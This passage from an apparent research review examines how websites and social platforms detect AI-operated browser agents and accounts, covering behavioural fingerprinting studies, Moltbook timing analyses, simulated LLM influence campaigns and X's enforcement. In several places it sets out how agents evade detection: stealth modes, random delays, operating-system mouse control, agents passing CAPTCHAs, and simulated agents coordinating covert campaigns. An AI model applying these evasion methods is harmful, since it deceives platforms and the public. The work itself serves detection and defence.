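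The error-free result of Kang and colleagues comes from 30 visits by each of six agents and one by each of 30 people. Their test pages were designed to bring out differences. In all 30 runs, four of the agents skipped the last page, and only the other two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer hovered over a panel. With 108 behavioural features and only 210 visits, a few such habits could separate everyone on this site, and they might not appear on another. A classifier using only the timing of page requests had an F1 score of 0.85, but it was poor at recognising people (0.54). The researchers didn't test later versions of the agents and expect to have to keep updating the classifier.

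### Traces of the automation software

A language model has to read the page and decide what to do, so an agent might pause, act in a burst and pause again. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues designed four features to measure this rhythm in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026). They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a software library that many agents use. They also gave their classifiers data from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and from simulations of older, scripted bots.

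The classifiers caught every agent session, but they didn't need the four features to do it. How often the mouse reported movement and how much the length of clicks varied were enough. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. Even when the researchers made agents replay recorded human pointer paths, the classifiers caught all 524 sessions. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are detecting automation software, not the model's reasoning. They expect that an agent controlling the mouse through the operating system would escape detection.

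The perfect scores may also partly reflect how the data was recorded. The researchers recorded the agents themselves but took the human data from a public dataset that others had recorded. A classifier could have partly learned to tell the two recording methods apart, in which case it would also flag replayed human movements. But Wang and colleagues recorded people and agents with the same script and also found that the agents' pointers jumped, so the main conclusion is probably right.

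Detectors built for older bots may mistake agents for people. When Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers only on people and simulated bots, one mistook 39% of the agent sessions for people, two mistook 30% to 35%, and one mistook none. A classifier can also catch every agent by raising false alarms. One that used a single feature did this by labelling everyone an agent.

### Six agents without their clicks

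A website can learn a lot before a visitor clicks anything. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up several decoy websites, or honeysites, with different defences. They sent six agents to them, along with older automation tools, and visited the sites themselves. From 1,370 visits, a classifier tried to identify the visitor using only technical details:

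| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Internet address and network provider | 0.54 |
| How the visitor sets up an encrypted connection | 0.42 |
| Browser settings | 0.93 |
| All of these | 0.99 |

The human visits all came from the researchers' own two laptops, so the classifier had to recognise only those computers rather than people in general. The result is better evidence of how the agents differ from one another. Agents that run in a company's cloud were the easiest to identify. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported the same unusual screen size. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to identify because they share the user's internet address and often the user's browser.

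Trying to hide sometimes made agents easier to detect. The "stealth" mode of one agent, Crawl4AI, reported its notification permission as "default", a value that real browsers don't use. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data centres that Cloudflare and Google already distrusted, although its ordinary cloud version mostly used home internet addresses.

An agent can be recognisable and still hard to stop. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence Fayolle and colleagues tried, including the CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings stopped only Crawl4AI among the six agents in their standard modes, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings.

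### Fourteen models in the same harness

Identifying the language model is harder than identifying the product, because many products can run on the same model. To isolate the model, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same harness in *Known By Their Actions*. The harness, Midscene.js, shows the model screenshots and carries out its actions. Each model attempted the same 1,050 tasks, drawn from four sets. Two sets (2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES) contained questions to answer from Wikipedia, and two (WebShop and DeepShop) contained requests to find products on Amazon.

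A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and moves between pages. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average gap between clicks and how widely the clicks were spread across the screen. They then trained a classifier to identify the AI model behind each session.

The F1 score of up to 96% reported in the abstract is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The macro-F1 across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. Guessing would give about 7%, so the models clearly behave differently.

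The classifier did more than separate strong models from weak ones. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model that answered only 3% of the FRAMES questions correctly, was one of the easiest to identify (90%), while Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88% correctly, was harder (69%).

Most of the information that identified a model came from timing. The most useful features included how long the model waited before its first action and how much the gaps between its actions varied. Each gap includes the time taken to read the page, choose an action and carry it out, so it depends partly on the servers that run the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running three models with two serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program still scored about 0.83 on data from the other, but they didn't vary the hardware or the location of the servers.

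An operator could disguise an agent's timing by adding random delays, and such delays sharply lowered the classifier's scores. Retraining the classifier on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, because it learned to rely more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed.

Changing the instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the researchers told every agent to shop the same way: make one short search, look at the results in order, and avoid going back to earlier pages. The macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

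Retraining requires labelled sessions from agents with the same delays or instructions. As with text detectors, a website can produce these sessions for a public agent but not for a troll operator's private setup. Varied training data helps somewhat. A classifier trained on both kinds of shopping instructions scored about 0.9 on each.

### New harnesses, sites and models

The fingerprint belongs to a combination of model and harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models again in Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness was close to guessing on the other. Changing the task or the website also did a lot of damage:

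| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Six models (guessing: 0.17)** | | |
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
| One harness | The other harness | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |
| **Fourteen models (guessing: 0.07)** | | |
| One set of tasks | The same set | 0.73–0.79 |
| One set of tasks | The other set on the same website | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets on a website | Either set | 0.71–0.81 |
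| Both sets on a website | The other website | 0.26–0.30 |

Training the classifier on both harnesses together recovered most of the accuracy. So the models leave a recognisable trace in each harness, but the classifier needs training examples from each one to detect it.

In some cases the classifier failed almost completely, which the averages don't show. Its F1 score for identifying Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES was 97% when the classifier was trained on FRAMES, but 2% when it was trained on the other set of Wikipedia questions.

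More candidate models also make identification harder. The macro-F1 fell from about 0.97 with two models to between 0.73 and 0.78 with all 14. A large platform would have to consider many more models, each in several harnesses and with different instructions.

The classifier would also have to handle sessions from models that weren't in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out each model in turn and measuring how well the classifier could tell that its sessions came from something new. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and highest, at 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Seed-2.0-Lite, usually the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets. On those three, the classifier tended to rate the new model's sessions as more familiar than sessions from the models it had trained on. A platform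 therefore can't rely on the classifier to detect when an operator switches to a new model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the website has already separated agents from people, and they included no sessions from human visitors or other bots. Their classifier could only choose among 14 models, so it would have labeled a human visitor as one of them.

### From a browser session to an account's log

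A platform could use much of this on its own website, because it can run a script on its pages and sees the same account come back day after day. Recognition can also be fast. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. Each key press counts as an event, so an agent could produce a hundred events by typing one comment. Recognizing an agent that pastes its comments would take longer.

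An account might take weeks to produce a hundred entries in the kind of log that IRL uses, because each entry is a whole post, reshare or reply. The log also leaves out the most useful evidence, such as how the pointer reached the reply button and whether the text appeared one letter at a time. Outside researchers can't recover these details from public data, though some have used the intervals between posts to look for AI-operated accounts. The scores from browser sessions are therefore weak evidence of how well an account's log would identify an agent.

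Some agents leave no clicks for the platform to record. The older crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested never ran the script on the page, and Fayolle and colleagues found that general chat assistants usually fetch pages in a similarly simple way. Software that posts through a platform's programming interface also leaves no clicks. The platform can see that a post arrived through the interface, but many openly labelled bots also post this way.

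An operator can still learn something from the requests a server receives. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, identified both the model and the harness behind simulated cyberattacks with about 90% accuracy, without any record of clicks. Their decoy services made the attacking agent name its model or write a short text before it could proceed. Much of the evidence therefore came from the agent's words, which a detector that uses only actions would ignore.

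Where a platform does have click data, it may be more useful for linking accounts than for judging individual ones. If 500 accounts that claim to belong to unconnected voters all enter text in the same rare way, one operator may be running them with a customised harness, but if they all enter text the way Browser Use does, they may just be using the same popular program. Even a perfect fingerprint of the software would not have shown what IntelEye's accounts were for.

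## Telling AI-operated from human-operated accounts on social platforms

An analyst who can't see an account's clicks or keystrokes has to work from what the account did in public and when. The studies that have tried this on AI-operated accounts show less than their headline figures suggest, because they mostly measured how regular an account's schedule is or what its profile looks like. None used inverse reinforcement learning. Simulated campaigns could now provide most of the data for a proper test.

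### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook admits only AI agents, so the question there was which agents a person was steering. The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each one at set intervals of at least four hours on Moltbook. At each "heartbeat", the agent reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li reasoned that an agent posting only on its heartbeats would do so at regular intervals, and that human prompting would make the intervals irregular.

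Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Two invented accounts, each with five posts between 8:00 and midnight, show how it works:

| | Posting times | Gaps (hours) | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 8:00, 12:00, 16:30, 20:00, 24:00 | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
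| Account B | 8:00, 8:30, 9:00, 23:00, 24:00 | 0.5, 0.5, 14, 1 | 4 | 5.78 | 1.44 |

Account B's gaps differ from the average by −3.5, −3.5, 10 and −3 hours. The squares of these differences average 33.4, and the square root of that is 5.78.

Li classified accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first two weeks, but 82% of them had posted fewer than five times and could not be classified. Li classified 15.3% of the other 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

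These cut-offs can easily mislabel an agent that nobody is steering. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability $p$, its coefficient is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, which is ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. An agent that posts three times at every four-hour heartbeat, with a minute between posts, scores about 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced.

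Automated accounts sometimes act in bursts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half came less than five seconds after the previous one, and some pairs of comments, each over 500 characters long, arrived within milliseconds of each other, faster than any person could type them. Li's measure excludes comments, so it would miss this evidence of automation.

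The accounts that Li classed as autonomous also posted more often than the theory predicts, with a median of 11.3 posts a day. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would make six. Many of the accounts probably followed some other schedule, possibly one set by a simple script.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no record of which agents people were steering, so the main check on the labels came from an unplanned outage. On January 31, 2026, Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to anyone. When it returned on February 3, it had reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that the labels were meaningful, reasoning that people who were actively steering their agents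 would reconnect them first.

However, the shutdown itself makes an account's timing irregular. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it, the one long gap raises its coefficient from 0 to about 1.5. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention correcting for the shutdown. Accounts that came back within hours had probably posted before the shutdown, while the overall figure includes many accounts that joined later and have no such gap. Early returners could therefore look irregular even if nobody was steering them.

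Some of the figures also conflict. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% of classified accounts that had irregular timing, and the dates given for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Li also reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous between February 3 and 6, and attributes this to agents on a heartbeat returning before people did. That is the opposite of the argument about the first six hours and is hard to reconcile with a reset that affected every agent. Li did the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

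The other evidence for the labels is mixed. When Li grouped posts by meaning, posts from accounts labelled human-influenced clustered in promotional and spam groups, which Li counts as independent support. But Li also scored posts for promotional wording and similar signs, and neither these scores nor the kind of Twitter account that owned an account had a detectable relationship with its timing. Li then traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion, and found that none started with an autonomous account. But the timing method could classify only four of the six accounts that posted first. Since 15.3% of accounts were labelled autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

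The timing evidence is more convincing for groups of accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the data. On 877 occasions, two or more of them commented on the same post, typically 12 seconds apart. They arrived about 12 minutes after the post appeared on average, so a race to comment first doesn't explain the short gaps. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. That seems likely, although their comments were more varied than usual, which Li says could also point to several operators.

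### Who answers whom

Li also found that when one Moltbook agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on one of the first's posts in only 1.09% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 19.7% for the platform's first three and a half days.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two studies counted. When an agent answers a comment under its own post, Holtz counts this as returning the contact, but Li does not. Holtz's data contain about 8,000 replies to comments, which could account for most of the roughly 6,900 pairs of agents that answered each other.

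Low reciprocity wouldn't identify AI-operated accounts on other platforms, because most of the human-run Russian trolls on Reddit also hardly ever replied to comments. Posting times wouldn't reliably identify them either. People also post irregularly, so on X a high coefficient could belong to a person or to an agent that posts in bursts, while a low one would flag the newspaper's headline bot. An operator could also easily add random delays. Even a correct "autonomous" label wouldn't reveal whose objective the account served, since people write the files that direct these agents, as 10a Labs pointed out.

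### What TRACE-Bot learned from behaviour

*TRACE-Bot* compares bots that use language models with ordinary users, which is closer to what a platform would want to know. Its developers tested it on the fox8 botnet's 1,140 accounts alongside 1,140 human accounts, and on BotSim-24, which contains 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 genuine users. The BotSim-24 labels are reliable because researchers created the bots. But Yang and Menczer identified the fox8 accounts from shared links, and nobody saw the software behind them.

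The system has two channels. In the text channel, GPT-2, an early language model, processes the words in an account's profile. The behaviour channel receives numbers, only some of which describe behaviour. They include follower counts, other profile data, and the scores that two detectors of AI-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, gave the account's tweets. Removing the text channel lowered accuracy on fox8 from 98.46% to 95.61%, but the system still used the scores from those detectors.

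The part that describes behaviour is a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. The developers compress this string with ordinary file-compression software and record the compressed length and how much the string shrank. A string of fifty Rs shrinks much more than an unpredictable mix of letters.

They also tested each kind of data separately, which gives the clearest view of what actions contribute:

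| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.16% | 55.00% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, so the peak accuracy of 98.46% is not evidence that behaviour distinguishes these accounts from human ones. The profile data include the account's creation date. The human accounts in the fox8 comparison come from datasets that researchers collected years before ChatGPT, so the date alone might separate many of them from the bots.

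Using only the sequence of actions, the system was right 88% of the time on fox8, which was better than with the text detectors. But Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose what all the fox8 accounts did. If so, ChatGPT only wrote the tweets, and the 88% reflects how recognisable that program was. The compressed length also depends on how many tweets the dataset holds for each account, which averaged 191 for the humans and 131 for the bots.

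On BotSim-24, classifying accounts by two measures of their action sequences' compressibility worked barely better than chance and caught only 36% of the bots. Actions may still contain information about such bots, because these measures leave out most of what an account did, including how it responded to other people. A fuller encoding such as the one Schneider and colleagues used might do better, but nobody seems to have tried it on these accounts.

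### Campaigns run by simulated agents

The fox8 and Moltbook data don't record any account's objective. In a simulation, researchers write each account's instructions, so they know its objective and can check whether a method recovers it.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents, all running on the same model (Llama 3.3 70B), on a simulated version of Twitter. Forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real people who had tweeted about the 2020 US election. The other ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag.

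In some runs, the ten campaign agents knew only this aim. In others, their instructions also named their teammates. In the most structured version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a coordinating agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times and measured how closely the agents worked together:

| | Shared aim only | Teammates named | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
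|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Ties that went both ways | 56% | 68% | 65% | – |
| Overlap in what pairs of agents reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaign agents clearly reshared teammates more often than they would have by choosing accounts at random, which would have sent about 18% of their reshares to teammates. They had no information about who their teammates were, so they presumably recognised posts that served the same aim.

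Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents that know who their teammates are coordinate nearly as much as agents that plan together. They write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the version with named teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase in coordination may therefore come from agents following those instructions.

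The researchers also argue that the agents reproduced the tactics of real influence operations, such as rings of accounts that reshare one another. They base this on earlier studies of real campaigns and leave a direct comparison with data from those campaigns for later. The resemblance is plausible for resharing but less clear for conversation, because nearly half or more of the campaign agents' comments went to one another, while most of the Russian trolls on Reddit almost never replied to comments.

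These logs would be a poor test of IRL as they stand. According to the appendix, a random number generator decided whether an agent would post, reshare, comment or follow, and the model then wrote the content. A reward inferred from those choices would partly describe the generator. The campaign agents stood out by whose posts they reshared, but the encodings described earlier don't record this. For example, the Twitter scheme of Luceri and colleagues treats resharing a teammate and resharing a stranger as the same action.

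The simulation offers some support for the idea that hiding reduces a campaign's reach. Ordinary agents reshared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents knew only their aim, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they planned together. The versions that reached more people also left stronger signs of coordination. But none of the agents were told to hide, so the experiment doesn't show how much reach a campaign would lose by hiding.

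### A larger simulation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns on a much larger scale. Its main experiments had 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 campaign operators, and one run had ten times as many of each. The operators tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects in one set of runs, and to lower trust in public institutions in another. For comparison, the researchers ran the same civilians without operators, and repeated each pair of runs 13 times.

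Here the model does choose the actions. At each step, an agent sees part of the platform and proposes one action from a list of those allowed. The same model, Gemma 4 31B, runs both operators and civilians, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart just by recognising the model. The system also records each actor's objective, its allowed actions and what it did.

The list of allowed actions is a problem for IRL, though, because it changes with the phase of the campaign. Each campaign goes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and operators can't publish campaign material until the fourth. IRL could wrongly infer from this restriction that operators dislike posting, and a classifier could learn to recognise the timetable instead of the objective.

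The published measures of activity also differ little between the two sets of objectives. Under both, the operators had contact with about 49% of civilians and got the maximum score for coordinated posting in every run. These measures are coarse, and the full sequences of actions might differ more. Olejnik and colleagues don't compare their operators with human troll farms, and they warn that the results depend on the model.

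### Why nobody knows yet whether IRL would work

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply IRL to the action logs of AI-operated social media accounts. In related work, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum-entropy IRL to payment fraud. *IR³* (2026) uses IRL to reconstruct the objective a language model learned from training on human feedback, and notes that few people have used IRL to audit models this way. It studies the model itself, whereas a platform has only a record of an account's actions.

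A direct test would have to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the model. Suppose that two models, X and Y, each run some accounts that campaign for a candidate and some that chat about football. The table gives invented shares of decisions in which the accounts post instead of waiting, along with the reward gaps that IRL would infer with a discount factor of 0:

| | Campaigning | Chatting about football |
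|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% (gap 1.39) | 60% (gap 0.41) |
| Model Y | 50% (gap 0) | 30% (gap −0.85) |

With either model, campaigning raises the inferred reward for posting. A classifier trained only on X's accounts would separate campaigners from football fans perfectly with a threshold of about 0.9, but would label all of Y's campaigners as football fans. A classifier trained only on Y's accounts would label all of X's football fans as campaigners.

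The closest existing experiment varied both the model and the personality files, but it measured text rather than sequences of actions. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and reported the results in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. Four agents had the same model but different personality files, and another four had the same files but different models. Average post or comment length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the personalities and from 96 to 216 across the models.

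Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality matters most. However, personality and model mattered about equally for their closest measure to an action, the number of communities an agent took part in. That number ranged from four to nine across the personalities and from one to six across the models. With only one agent per condition, some of these differences could be chance. The personalities, such as a contrarian and a patient explainer, also aren't objectives, since two contrarians could be working for opposite sides.

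### A test that would fill the gap

A better experiment would give several models the same set of objectives, such as promoting a candidate, lowering trust in an institution, starting quarrels and chatting about football. Every account should have the same harness, wake-up schedule and audience, and the model should choose each action itself from a fixed list that includes doing nothing. Researchers should also word each instruction in several ways and reserve some wordings for the test, so that a classifier can't succeed by learning how agents react to one prompt.

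Researchers would test the same model with different objectives by training a classifier on some of the model's accounts and using it to identify the objectives of the others. They would test the same objective with different models by training the classifier on accounts from all but one model and testing it on accounts from the remaining model. If the classifier succeeded only in the first test, a platform would need labelled examples from every model that operators use. If it succeeded in both, that would be good evidence that an objective has a recognisable effect on an account's actions, distinct from the model's effect.

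The goal-recognition method in *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) would fit this design. It learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from examples, then scores a new trajectory against each policy. Suppose an unknown account run by model X posts eight times and waits twice. The probability of this record is $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, or 0.0067, under X's campaigning policy and $0.6^8 \times 0.4^2$, or 0.0027, under its football policy. The record is therefore about 2.5 times as likely under the campaigning policy, which is weak evidence. A record of fifty decisions in the same proportions would be almost 100 times as likely under that policy.

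This scoring needs only policies, so researchers should compare IRL with simple counts of actions, which did as well on Reddit. IRL might have an advantage if conditions change. Researchers could test this by hiding some accounts' posts from everyone else and checking whether the inferred rewards predict how the accounts respond, though hiding posts would be hard to arrange on a real platform. A table of counts would predict no change within any given state.

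The researchers should also instruct some of the accounts to avoid detection. If they ran a text classifier on the same accounts, they could test whether disguising actions reduces reach more than disguising words does.

The number of separate runs would matter more than the number of accounts, because agents in the same run react to one another. For the same reason, all accounts from one run should go into the same set, either training or test. Computing time could limit the number of runs. Orlando and colleagues needed about an hour for each round of their 50-agent simulation, or about 50 hours for a full run, although experiments by Olejnik and colleagues show that much larger simulations are possible.

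A simulation alone couldn't show whether the method distinguishes AI-operated accounts from human ones, because its "ordinary users" are also language models. Testing this would require real people to take part in the same conversations, with their consent, and some of them would need to pursue the same objectives as the agents. Otherwise, a classifier might separate AI-operated campaigners from ordinary people, and no one could tell whether it had detected AI operation or campaigning.

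## From a detection score to a decision about an account

A platform that scores its accounts still has to decide which ones to suspend, check or leave alone. Hostile accounts are usually rare, so even if a detector does well on a test with equal numbers of hostile and ordinary accounts, most of the accounts it flags on the platform would belong to ordinary users.

### Why most flags would be wrong

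Suppose a platform screens 100,000 accounts, of which 1% are hostile. On Twitter, Luceri and colleagues' IRL detector caught 79.5% of the trolls and wrongly flagged 16.8% of ordinary users. At those rates, it would catch 795 of the 1,000 hostile accounts and flag about 16,600 of the 99,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged accounts would be hostile.

The table adds the rates that Schneider and colleagues report for Reddit accounts' first ten actions:

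| Detector | Hostile accounts caught | Ordinary accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL rewards, Twitter | 795 | 16,632 | 4.6% |
| GAIL, Reddit | 888 | 8,440 | 9.5% |
| IRL policy, Reddit | 894 | 10,080 | 8.1% |
| Empirical policy, Reddit | 907 | 11,640 | 7.2% |
| Text embedding, Reddit | 817 | 17,080 | 4.6% |

In the Reddit experiment itself, 91% of GAIL's flags were right, because the researchers tested it on equal numbers of trolls and organic accounts. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. A GAIL flag multiplies the odds that an account is hostile by the share of trolls caught divided by the share of ordinary accounts flagged, which is about ten. On the platform, the odds start at 1 to 99:

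$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.888}{0.0853}\approx 0.105$$

The odds after a flag are therefore still only about 1 to 10.

For half of the flags to be right, GAIL would have to catch the same share of trolls while flagging only 0.9% of ordinary accounts, instead of 8.5%. For nine in ten to be right, it could flag only 0.1% of them. A platform can lower the false-alarm rate by flagging only the highest scores, but it then misses more trolls, and neither study reports how many. Each Reddit run included about 99 organic accounts, so a rate of 0.9% would mean less than one false alarm per run on average. Schneider and colleagues had 11,965 organic accounts, so they could have measured low rates more precisely.

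The real base rate might be well below 1%. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) describes X's August 2026 report of a farm of 200,000 Chinese bots, of which 200 (0.1%) allegedly focused on posting against AI data centres. If a detector as accurate as GAIL were used to find those 200, about 1% of the accounts it flagged would be correct matches.

In other places, the base rate is high. *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a post by the investor Paul Graham on which X had hidden 34 of the 59 replies as possible spam. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said language-model bots had written 95% of the hidden replies. If so, bots wrote at least 32 of the 59. At that base rate, more than 90% of the flags from a detector with GAIL's error rates would be correct. A mediocre detector is therefore much more useful if the platform first narrows the search to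 places where it has other reasons to expect hostile accounts.

All these figures assume that the error rates carry over to a new setting. They may not, as happened with the text detector tested on the fox8 botnet. People ran the trolls in both studies, so the error rates for AI-operated accounts could be higher or lower.

### Which ordinary users a detector would flag

False alarms would tend to fall on the same people, because their habits persist and a detector that works from habits will probably repeat its mistake.

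A local newspaper's account posts links all day and rarely replies to anyone, much like most of the Russian trolls on Reddit. A charity that writes and schedules the week's posts on Monday might look similar, and its regular timing could also make it look automated.

People who use assistive tools are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged by detectors that analyse clicks and typing. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, and someone who controls a computer with their eyes may move the pointer in jumps. Both resemble the behaviour that revealed browser agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. That experiment included 56 students, too few to show how often such a detector would flag disabled users.

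A troll detector might also wrongly flag openly automated accounts. X's *About automated account labels* gives disaster early-warning systems and bots that help people find vaccine appointments as examples of such accounts. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts that use X's programming interface to carry a label, state who operates them and link to an account that a person manages. A disaster-warning bot posts whether or not anyone responds, so a detector might flag it even though its operator has hidden nothing. A platform could exempt labelled accounts from a search for hidden automation, but it shouldn't exempt them from its other rules, because an operator can honestly label an account that spreads propaganda.

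### What a score can support

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged account is hostile, acting is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C$$

where $B$ is the benefit of acting against a hostile account and $C$ is the harm of doing the same to an ordinary one. In the GAIL example, the harm would have to be less than about a tenth of the benefit. Automatic suspension probably fails this test, since a wrongly suspended user may lose years of contacts. A brief request for more evidence might pass.

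The most obvious use of a detection score is to choose accounts for human review. At five minutes per account, analysts would need about 780 hours to review all 9,328 accounts that GAIL flagged. One in every 10 or 11 would be hostile, compared with one in 100 accounts chosen at random. Analysts would need evidence that the detector hadn't used, such as IP addresses or links to known trolls, because if they looked only at the posting pattern, they might repeat the detector's mistakes.

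Schneider and colleagues recommend sending low-confidence cases to analysts instead of enforcing automatically. This is sensible, but the platform first has to adjust the confidence for the base rate, the share of its accounts that are trolls. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users gives an account a 90% probability of being a troll. If that figure is right for a balanced sample, the odds are 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of accounts are trolls, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The classifier would have to give a probability of 99% before the account was as likely to be a troll as not.

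Analysts could also rank accounts by how many people they reach. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher found no engagement with most of the Chinese bots X had blamed for opposition to data centres. Removing such accounts would do little for public debate, even if the platform were certain about them.

Combining behaviour with text would help, as Schneider and colleagues suggest. If GAIL and the text classifier made independent mistakes, both would flag about 730 of the hostile accounts and 1,460 of the ordinary ones, so a third of the accounts flagged by both would be hostile. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because both might flag an ordinary user who mostly posts links to political news.

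Scores can also help analysts assess groups of accounts. Suppose 20 accounts that claim to be unconnected keep sharing the same obscure links, and GAIL flags 12 of them. At its normal false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than two flags among 20 ordinary accounts, and 12 or more would occur by chance about once in 100 million such groups. But this calculation assumes the false alarms are independent, and accounts with a shared interest often have similar habits, so 20 local newspapers could easily produce 12 flags. The analyst should compare the group with similar communities before concluding that somebody is coordinating it.

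### What X does

X's measures in 2026 mainly address whether software runs an account. Since February, software can reply to a post through X's API only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The rule doesn't cover replies typed by hand, and an AI agent that operates a browser could presumably try to pass its replies off as typed.

In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes Bier as explaining that engaging with users through AI "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". Bier objected to how the accounts worked, whatever their purpose.

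*X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) quotes posts in which Bier said that most of the accounts posted about AI to build a following and attract paid promotions from AI companies, and that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. Taken literally, that would leave about four of the 42,000 accounts with some other motive. The figure is probably rhetorical, but it suggests that most of the AI-operated accounts a platform finds when looking for trolls will be spammers.

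X has disclosed very little about how it identifies these accounts. The clearest criterion is in a statement by Bier, quoted by Social Media Today, that X will probably suspend an account and all associated accounts "if a human is not tapping on the screen," even if the owner is only experimenting. Read literally, this would include people who use voice control. The statement describes what X is looking for but doesn't name the signals that would reveal it, and neither do Bier's posts about the July removals.

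In October, X added a "liveness check". When its systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X asks the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead. Hutchinson doesn't report which kinds of activity trigger the check.

Using an unreliable score to trigger a check like this is much better than using it to suspend accounts, because most people flagged by mistake can clear themselves in seconds. But if 5% of the 8,440 ordinary users in the GAIL example couldn't or wouldn't complete the check, about 420 would fail it, nearly half as many as the hostile accounts GAIL caught.

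The check also shows only that a person is present. Every employee of a troll farm could pass it, while an honest warning bot would need its owner to complete it. One person might be able to complete the check for many AI-operated accounts, unless X notices that the same face or phone keeps appearing.

X's policies cover automation, and they also ban using manufactured identities for disruptive or deceptive behaviour. X could therefore act against a human troll who passes the liveness check, but it would need evidence other than the check.

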